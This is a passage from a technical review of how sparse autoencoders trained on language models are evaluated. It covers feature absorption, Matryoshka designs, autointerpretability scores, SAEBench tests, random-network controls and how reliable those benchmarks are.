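| Active on "short" (10% of words) | Both latents | Only the "short" latent |
| Active on other S-words (20% of words) | The S latent | The S latent |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution to L0 | 0.10 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30 |
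| S-words that the S latent detects | All | Two thirds |

With absorption, the encoder measures the S latent along *s* − *t*, which switches it off for "short" because (*s* − *t*)·(*s* + *t*) = 0. Other S-words still activate it, since (*s* − *t*)·*s* = 1. Reconstruction is equally good with or without absorption, but absorption is sparser, so it scores better. Yet the S latent now misses a third of the words it appears to stand for. Someone who looked only at the words that activate it would not notice, because they all start with S.

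Chanin and colleagues proved that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as the "short" latent takes over more of the S direction, so training can gradually reach full absorption. Their proof allows the combined direction *s* + *t* to be longer than 1. If its length must be 1, as in Bricken and colleagues' method, the "short" latent needs a value of about 1.41 to compensate. The penalty is then proportional to 0.34 instead of 0.30, still less than 0.40.

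They confirmed absorption with artificial data built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, absorption appeared only between those two. It also appeared in a slightly larger experiment with BatchTopK, which has no sparsity penalty. In that case, merging two latents frees a place for another, which improves the reconstruction.

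### Absorption in real language models

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using hundreds of autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published. They chose the task of naming a word's first letter because the correct answers are known. In one autoencoder, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S-words it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word. Instead, latent 1085 activated, as it does on variants of "short".

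Latent 1085 pointed only slightly in the direction that a linear probe had found for S, about a fifth as much as latent 6510 usually did. But it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the answer, but had no significant effect when the researchers had first removed the S direction from it. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone could give, because it shows the model used the S direction carried by latent 1085 to name the letter.

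They measured how common absorption was as a share of the words that the probe classified correctly. A word counted as a case of absorption if the letter's own latents missed it and one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the answer. Every autoencoder they tested showed some absorption, and larger and sparser ones showed more. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakened. It also works only in the first 18 layers, because after that the model has moved the information about the letter to another position in the text.

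No single latent in any autoencoder recognised first letters as well as the probe did. Latents in autoencoders with a low L0 tended to be right when they fired but missed many words, while those in autoencoders with a high L0 tended to catch more words but were wrong more often. Chanin and colleagues accepted some cases in which a concept is spread over several latents. For example, one autoencoder had separate latents for capital and lower-case L, a split that is easy to see and may even be useful. Absorption is more dangerous because the gaps it leaves are hard to predict. Someone using a deception latent to monitor a model might miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

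### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to discourage absorption. They called sparsity "only an imperfect proxy for interpretability". Their autoencoder had 65,536 latents in nested groups, named after Russian dolls. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the groups:

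loss = Σ over groups *m* of ‖*x* − *x̂ₘ*‖² + a small extra term

In the example above, suppose the S latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is not. If the S latent is inactive on "short", the smallest group reconstructs nothing of *s* + *t*, so its squared error is 2. If the S latent is active, the error is only 1. Absorption now increases the error, which discourages it, but this doesn't happen if both latents are in the same group.

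Bussmann and colleagues compared their design with BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. With an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka autoencoders were also better at isolating one concept so that a researcher could remove it without disturbing others, and their latents were about as easy to interpret. Most other designs did worse on such tests as they grew, while Matryoshka autoencoders generally improved or stayed the same. They took about 50% longer to train, and their reconstruction was slightly worse. A researcher who chose between the two designs by plotting explained variance against L0 would have picked BatchTopK, which had nearly ten times as much absorption.

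Bussmann and colleagues took the result as a sign that other problems with autoencoders might also have simple solutions. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested design does not guarantee that retraining the autoencoder will produce the same useful latents.

Reconstruction can also improve while individual latents become less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents in TopK autoencoders stay active when someone rephrases a text without changing its meaning. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, and raised *k*, the maximum number of active latents, from 32 to 128. In their largest autoencoders, the reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89. But averaged over three autoencoder sizes, the chance that a rare latent stayed active after rephrasing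 fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Rare latents often barely ranked in the top *k*, so a small change in wording could push them out. Some of them may represent particular words rather than meanings, and those should switch off when the wording changes.

Huang and colleagues recovered about 9 percentage points by adding a training loss term that keeps a text's active latents ranked above the closest inactive ones when the wording changes. Reconstruction changed little, so a curve of reconstruction against L0 would not have shown the improvement.

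## How are an autoencoder's units scored for interpretability, and what does the score miss?

Explained variance and L0 do not measure whether a person can tell what a latent stands for. A person could find out by reading the texts that activate it, but the largest GPT-4 autoencoder has 16 million latents, too many to check this way, so researchers gave the job to language models. The autointerpretability score measures how well a language model, given only a short description of a latent, can predict when that latent is active.

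### From example texts to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. It has three steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record how active a neuron is on each token.
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts on which the neuron was most active, and have it write a short description.
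3. Give GPT-4 the description and other excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation on every token.

The score is the correlation between the actual activations *a* and the predictions *p*:

score = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

The score depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 4 and 2 for activations of 0, 0, 8 and 4 score a perfect 1. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

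*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to autoencoders and replaced the predictions with yes-or-no questions. A latent is inactive on almost all text, so knowing when it is active matters more than knowing how strongly. In detection, the judging model reads a description and an excerpt and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the judging model decides whether they fit the description. Suppose a latent is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers, and its description is just "the word 'bank'". The description could do well on fuzzing because it picks out the right word, but worse on detection because it also fits texts about money.

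Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues. They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted example texts. Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

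Benchmarks such as *SAEBench* (2025), a set of autoencoder tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, now commonly use a small detection test. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure. One model writes a description from 15 excerpts that activate the latent. A judge then labels 14 other excerpts: the two with the strongest activations, two sampled with a preference for strong activations, and ten chosen at random.

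| Test | What the judge predicts | Score | Score without using the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activation on each token | Correlation | About 0 |
| Detection | Whether the latent is active in an excerpt | Share correct | 0.5 by guessing |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens fit | Share correct | 0.5 by guessing |
| SAEBench | Which of 14 excerpts activate the latent | Share correct | 0.71 by always answering "inactive" |

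The last figure is 10/14, or about 0.71, if none of the random excerpts activates the latent. A benchmark score of 0.8 is therefore less impressive than it looks.

### High-scoring descriptions with many errors

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They tested each neuron on sentences containing words or phrases that fitted its description, and searched a large collection of text for other strings that activated it. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fitted (the precision), and only 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the description (the recall), with an average F1 score of 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Randomly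 matched descriptions had an F1 score of 0, so the original descriptions did contain real information.

A wrong description can score well because the test excerpts rarely reveal the mistake. Huang, Geiger and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues' score used five excerpts with top activations and five random ones, so the mistake shows only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the five random excerpts will include one about 0.5% of the time, and the wrong description can get a perfect score the rest of the time.

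Huang, Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output as their descriptions suggested. For example, they ran the model on "The year after 2023 is" but replaced the activations of supposed year neurons with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carried the year, the model should have output 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons for numbers did better, but much worse than neurons selected by how closely their activations matched the relevant words.

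These results do not apply directly to autoencoders, since Paulo and colleagues found that latents scored significantly higher than neurons. But the problem with rare mistakes comes from the choice of test excerpts, so it affects descriptions of latents too.

### When a latent misses its own concept

Even a good description of the texts that activate a latent does not show how many similar texts fail to activate it, as "short" failed to activate the S latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) looked for such failures in an autoencoder with a million latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. They had GPT-4.1-mini write ten texts similar to 15 excerpts that activated a latent, then counted how many of the ten also activated it. They used no written description, so a bad description could not make a good latent look insensitive.

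Of 1,347 latents with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check that the texts were fair tests, people compared 62 texts that did not activate a latent with excerpts that did. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating excerpts.

About 6% of the high-scoring latents missed at least half of the similar texts. The share among all latents could be different, because Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of their initial 10,000. They excluded rare latents and those that often stopped being active when an excerpt was shortened.

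Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. At a fixed size, autoencoders with a higher L0 were more sensitive. This seems to conflict with the rephrasing experiments of Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in which rare latents became less reliable as L0 rose, and the autoencoder's size made little difference. The choice of texts may explain the disagreement. Tian and colleagues mostly used each latent's strongest examples, while Huang, Jiang and colleagues also included texts on which a latent barely passed the activation cutoff. When the text was rephrased, latents closest to the cutoff switched off in 94% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

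### Weak activations, effects on the output and long descriptions

Describing a latent from its strongest examples can miss what its weaker activations mean. Paulo and colleagues found that these descriptions were short and specific but did not help the judge recognise excerpts with weak activations. Descriptions based on the whole range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too vague. A test that uses only strong examples favours the specific descriptions and does not show what they leave out.

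The score also doesn't measure a latent's effect on the model's output. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences, but the description "full stops" would score equally well in either case.

The reverse also happens. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the texts that activated it had no simple pattern in common. They therefore proposed an intervention score, which measures how much more likely a description seems to a judge after it reads text generated with the latent artificially activated:

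score = average of log *P*(description | altered text) − average of log *P*(description | normal text)

Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure than those with high ones, so a low autointerpretability score does not prove that a latent is meaningless. Other researchers have tested whether a high score predicts good steering.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledged that their scores also ignore a description's length, although they consider shorter descriptions more useful. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free text with a structured language for describing patterns. The resulting descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent, which suggests that ordinary descriptions are often longer than necessary. Free text can also be ambiguous. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions of neurons contained the phrase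 "related to", and Huang, Geiger and colleagues asked whether "pizza and related food items" meant pizza ingredients, all Italian food or both.

### What an average hides

Researchers usually compare autoencoders by the average score of a random sample of latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that this average gives a latent that is active on half of all tokens the same weight as one that is almost never active. They described an extreme case in which most latents each detect one pair of words, while a few dense latents account for nearly all of the reconstruction.

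The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem:

| | Word-pair latents | Dense latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,900 | 100 |
| Score of each | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| How often each is active | 0.01% of tokens | 50% of tokens |
| Average number active at once | 0.99 | 50 |

plain average = (9,900 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.55) / 10,000 ≈ 0.95
average weighted by frequency = (0.99 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.55) / 50.99 ≈ 0.56

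On a typical token, about 50 of the 51 active latents are ones that nobody can describe well, even though the plain average makes the autoencoder look excellent.

When Smith and colleagues compared real autoencoders, the plain averages showed no clear pattern. The weighted averages showed that nearly all types became less interpretable as L0 rose, and latents that were active more often tended to score lower. They were unsure whether developers should try to remove these frequent latents, which might represent something meaningful but not yet understood.

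Weighting by frequency is a drawback for safety work because a latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour would hardly affect the average, however badly it was described. In the example, each dense latent counts 5,000 times as much as a word-pair latent.

Zhang and Wang (2026) also account for activation strength in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They define a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation on a token, averaged over tokens. Across hundreds of autoencoders, the most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable and more likely to duplicate one another. In a typical autoencoder with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active supplied 7.8% of the activation, and in some they supplied over 30%.

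### Scoring without a written description

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the description is bad. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes this ambiguity by leaving out the description. In its intruder test, a person or a language model sees five excerpts with highlighted tokens. Four activate the latent, and the task is to find the one that does not. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

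The four activating excerpts have similar activation strengths, so researchers can test weak and strong activations separately. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Their results had a 0.85 correlation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so a language model can apparently replace people in this test. However, two researchers who know autoencoders well are not typical readers.

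The intruder test shows whether the texts that activate a latent have something in common, even if what they share is hard to put into words. It does not show whether the latent misses other texts of the same kind. A latent active on only half of all harmful requests could get a perfect score, so researchers also need to test its sensitivity.

Other researchers have kept written descriptions but tested them more thoroughly. *FADE* (2025) reports four measures, including how a latent responds to examples of the described concept and whether its effect on the output matches the description. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an AI agent propose competing descriptions and write prompts to test them. This produced better descriptions than writing them in one attempt. Such an agent could include "2001" in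 a prompt instead of relying on a random excerpt to contain it.

### How much of the score comes from the test

A score is useful for comparing autoencoders only if it depends more on the autoencoder than on the details of the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random choice of excerpts, the model that wrote the descriptions and how the descriptions were worded. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation scores on one small model, the random choice of excerpts accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

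Some of this variation is legitimate, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But the random choice of excerpts also changed which latents scored highest, and it should not have. With simulation or detection, the ten highest-scoring latents from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores were more stable. Detection was the most reliable test overall, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even though Paulo and colleagues had found that fuzzing agreed best with people.

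The way testers build the excerpts can also reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. Excerpts that did not activate the latent had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and those that did had 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that only counted the marks, without using the description or the text. Given the number of marks in the inactive excerpts, the rule was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive excerpts, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had judged them. Without that number, a version of the rule still reached 90.2% on 500 new latents.

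This does not mean that the judges were counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of excerpt the same pattern of marks, the accuracy of one judge, a Llama model, barely changed. Chen also found no proof that published rankings were wrong. In a simulation test without clues about position, one judge's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.33 when it had the right descriptions and at 0.01 when the descriptions were shuffled, so the descriptions helped. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the score of the best rule that ignores the description. That comparison would not expose every problem, because autoencoders that have random directions or were trained on random networks can score close to ordinary ones.

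## Do the scores show that a sparse autoencoder found real features?

A feature is real here if the language model represents it whether or not anyone trains an autoencoder. Researchers have no list of such features, so they use indirect tests. They check latents against concepts that people have labelled, create artificial data from features they chose themselves, and compare ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones.

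### What SAEBench tests

Three of the eight tests in *SAEBench* measure reconstruction at a given L0, autointerpretability and absorption. The other five use labelled data to find out what someone can do with the latents:

| Test | What the tester does | Sign of a good autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-sparse probing | Trains a linear probe on only the *k* latents that best separate texts with a concept from texts without it | The probe is accurate even with one latent |
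| RAVEL | Edits latents to change one fact about a city or a Nobel laureate | That fact changes and others do not |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removes latents linked to a misleading cue from a biased classifier | The classifier becomes more accurate |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removes latents linked to one class, such as nurses | Only the classifier for that class gets worse |
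| Unlearning | Suppresses latents that are active on dangerous biology | The model fails biology questions but still answers others |

In RAVEL, a tester tries to make the model place Paris in Japan by copying some latents from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". The model then completes sentences, which should now put Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the intended change succeeds and how well the other facts stay the same.

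For SCR, the tester trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learns gender along with profession. The tester then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and tries the classifier on all four combinations:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

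TPP works with several classes at once:

TPP = fall in accuracy for the chosen class − average fall for the other classes

If removing the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the accuracy of the classifiers for other professions by 3 points on average, the TPP score is the difference, 0.12. SCR and TPP are demanding because a concept disappears completely only if the tester removes every latent that carries it, whereas a RAVEL edit can succeed by changing a few important latents.

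Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. On Gemma, at the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight tests (probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and absorption), although TopK and BatchTopK reconstructed activations better. Gated autoencoders recovered more of the loss than P-anneal autoencoders but had more absorption. In an online summary, Karvonen and colleagues add that types designed mainly to improve reconstruction were often hard to tell apart. They concluded that better scores on the older metrics did not reliably mean better scores on the more practical tests.

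Larger autoencoders recovered more of the loss and had higher autointerpretability scores, but most types other than Matryoshka got worse at SCR and absorption.

Some rankings depended on details of the experiment. In the first release of *SAEBench*, in December 2024, ReLU autoencoders had relatively little absorption. After an improvement to their training, they had the most absorption, and Karvonen and colleagues suspected that many dead latents had caused the earlier result. Matryoshka's lead on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts such as professions only weakly.

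### Recovering features that researchers planted

Labelled concepts cover only a tiny part of what a language model represents, but with artificial data a researcher can check every feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four types of autoencoder with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so that both settings matched the data. For each true direction, they looked for the latent with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

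In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

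In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The frequencies help explain how the autoencoders could reconstruct the data so well. In this data, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An autoencoder can therefore miss the rarest half of the features and score almost as well.

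Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, because features in real models are correlated. But their test is unusually hard in another respect. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features create interference of about 0.45 along the direction of any other feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, 20 features would interfere only about a fifth as much, although nobody knows how many features are active there. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how many features an autoencoder finds in a language model. The experiment does show that explained variance is not a reliable measure of recovery, because all four types of autoencoder explained the same share of the variance but recovered very different numbers of features.

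### Partly random autoencoders

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues borrowed the logic of the 2018 saliency tests. If a score shows that training discovered features, an autoencoder that cannot learn properly should do much worse. They built three such controls:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use each one.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, which largely determine when each latent is active, while the thresholds and directions are free to change.
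- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160 on Gemma-2-2B:

| | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
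| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

JumpReLU autoencoders gave similar results. The fully trained version explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen decoder and about 58% to 60% for the two fully frozen controls.

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say that the controls match trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). This makes the controls sound better than they were, because the figures come from different controls. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on RAVEL but did worse at probing. No control matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across 30 comparisons on three layers of two language models, the trained autoencoder was significantly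 better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing with one latent in 21 and on RAVEL in 20.

The size of a gap also depends on the baseline. Guessing would score 0.50 at probing, but *SAEBench* reports 0.65 on the same layer for a probe that uses a single number from the raw activation and no autoencoder. The trained autoencoder scored 0.07 higher than that probe and the frozen decoder 0.04 higher, while the other two controls scored barely higher.

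The soft-frozen decoder is the hardest control to interpret, because it may have learned a good deal. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction *r*, and the model has a feature *f* at right angles to it. The latent may move to

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*

The similarity between *d* and *r* is 0.8, which satisfies the rule. But *d*'s similarity to the feature is now 0.6, about thirty times what chance would typically produce in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction is practically zero. That rules out a close match between *d* and the feature, but not a similarity of 0.6. The encoder can also learn exactly when the feature is present. An interpretability score of 0.87 or 0.88 for this control (the paper gives both) is therefore weak evidence that interpretability scores don't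 depend on learning.

They also tried stricter limits. When each direction had to keep a similarity of 0.95, explained variance fell to 69% and the probing score to 0.64, but the RAVEL score was still 0.68. Even under this limit, a latent could have a similarity of 0.31 to a real feature.

The fully frozen controls give cleaner evidence. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, so this score depends on learning when to activate. Probing scores depend much less on learning. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a labelled concept by luck. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

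Each control still learned something, since only one half of the autoencoder was random. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested a harsher control, with random weights throughout and a threshold that kept L0 the same. It did worse than the original on all six tests. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, SCR from 0.21 to zero, and probing with five latents from 0.86 to 0.74. The autointerpretability score fell from 0.79 to 0.69, which is no better than always answering "inactive", so the descriptions of the random latents were apparently useless.

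### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the autoencoder. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of similar size. One version kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input), and another randomized these too. They also used the models as they were before any training. Then they trained ordinary TopK autoencoders on the models' activations.

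In many settings, the autoencoders trained on random networks had about the same fuzzing scores and reconstruction quality as those trained on the real model. The similarity was greatest in the larger models. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. As another control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with new random noise, so that a word had no consistent representation. Fuzzing scores then fell to near chance.

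A random network still receives real text, and the same word always enters it as the same list of numbers. An autoencoder can therefore find latents for individual words. In an untrained Pythia model, one latent was active on "papers" and another on "trainers". A description such as "the word 'papers'" is correct and easy to check, so its high score is justified. But that score can reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned.

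Heap and colleagues found a difference by measuring how many different tokens activate a latent. If *pᵢ* is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

A latent that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. It stayed lower in the random networks. But high entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

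Karvonen and colleagues responded by running their own tests on trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. In the online edition of *SAEBench*, they report that trained models generally scored significantly higher on every measure except TPP. They advise caution, because most of the tests are meant for comparing autoencoders on the same model. For example, a classifier for professions is already less accurate on a random network, which distorts TPP. The favourable results have the same problem, because a trained network contains more information about professions than a random one, and an autoencoder can score higher just by passing that information along.

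The two sets of results are compatible, because Heap and colleagues claimed only that average interpretability scores don't prove that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

### Features that change with the random seed

If an autoencoder finds features that are really in a model, it should find the same ones when trained again. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 by training autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. According to Chanin, they found that only about 30% of features appeared in both runs.

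The other 70% could still be real. Suppose a model had 100,000 features and each run found a random 30,000 of them. Any two runs would then share about 30% of their features, even though every one was real. But the results on artificial data suggest that autoencoders are more likely to find common features, in which case two runs should share more than 30%. Whatever the explanation, a researcher cannot treat the latents of one autoencoder as the list of a model's concepts. If one run produced no deception latent, for example, that would not be evidence that the model has no deception feature.

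### Testing the tests

In May 2026, Chanin, who helped create SAEBench and led the study of absorption, examined six of SAEBench's measures, leaving out absorption and unlearning. One of the six was sae-probes, a later addition that extends *k*-sparse probing from 5 datasets to 113 and tunes each probe more carefully.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The difference between two scores that each have a standard deviation *s* has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Allowing for the small number of repeats, someone who tests two autoencoders once each needs a difference of about 3.93*s* to be 95% confident that it is real:

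| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| *k*-sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On this scale, the 0.03 difference in probing between the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder would be too small to trust from a single run of each. Korznikov and colleagues used three runs, and the difference was still not statistically significant.

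Chanin also followed four autoencoders through training. With 50 or more latents removed, TPP scores fell for all four as training went on. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders even at the standard setting of 10 latents. Chanin treats such a decline as a clear sign of a bad test, assuming that training makes an autoencoder better. That assumption is open to question because training improves reconstruction and sparsity, and pursuing these can make latents worse, as happens in absorption. A falling score might therefore sometimes reflect real damage.

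Stronger evidence comes from data with known features. Chanin used SynthSAEBench, an artificial model that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published in 2026. It has 16,384 features, some much more common than others. About two thirds are arranged in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, a feature for the word "short" would have "starts with S" as its parent. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five types on this data and used rank correlation to compare their test scores with how closely their latents matched the true feature directions.

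For probing with 16 latents, the correlation between an autoencoder's score and its quality was 0.49 on single features and over 0.8 on combinations of features. For TPP with 10 latents removed, it was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 latents removed but −0.64 with 500, so better autoencoders tended to get worse scores when 500 were removed.

Chanin then built a perfect dictionary, whose latents had the directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features. On SCR with 10 latents removed, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, possibly because a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents to represent the misleading cue. The test still removes ten, and the other eight or nine may carry information that the classifier needs.

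Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The case against SCR is strong at high settings and weaker at the standard one. At the standard setting, SCR's correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial model, but each figure comes from only five trained autoencoders. TPP looks poor at the standard setting. With 500 latents removed, it tracked the truth fairly well (0.60), but it tracked it even better for concepts the autoencoders were too small to include (0.71), so it was probably measuring something else.

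The most reliable test was sae-probes. Its scores hardly varied when repeated, it improved steadily during training, and it distinguished between autoencoders better than any other metric except reconstruction. But it does not test the decoder, which is half of the autoencoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions, so that each latent had a direction unrelated to its meaning, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. The autointerpretability score did not change either, while RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Steering a model with a latent requires the right direction, which neither sae-probes nor autointerpretability can confirm.

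Chanin could not check autointerpretability or RAVEL against ground truth, because artificial features have no names and no language model uses them. RAVEL gives similar scores on repeated runs, but this shows only that it measures something consistently.

### What remains of SAEBench's conclusions

Matryoshka autoencoders came first on five tests. Two of these were SCR and TPP, and on a third, probing, all types of autoencoder scored within a narrow range. The case for Matryoshka therefore depends mainly on RAVEL and absorption. The advantage on absorption is large and the design explains it, so Chanin's findings don't undermine it. They do weaken the claim that only Matryoshka autoencoders separate concepts better as they grow, because much of the evidence for it came from SCR.

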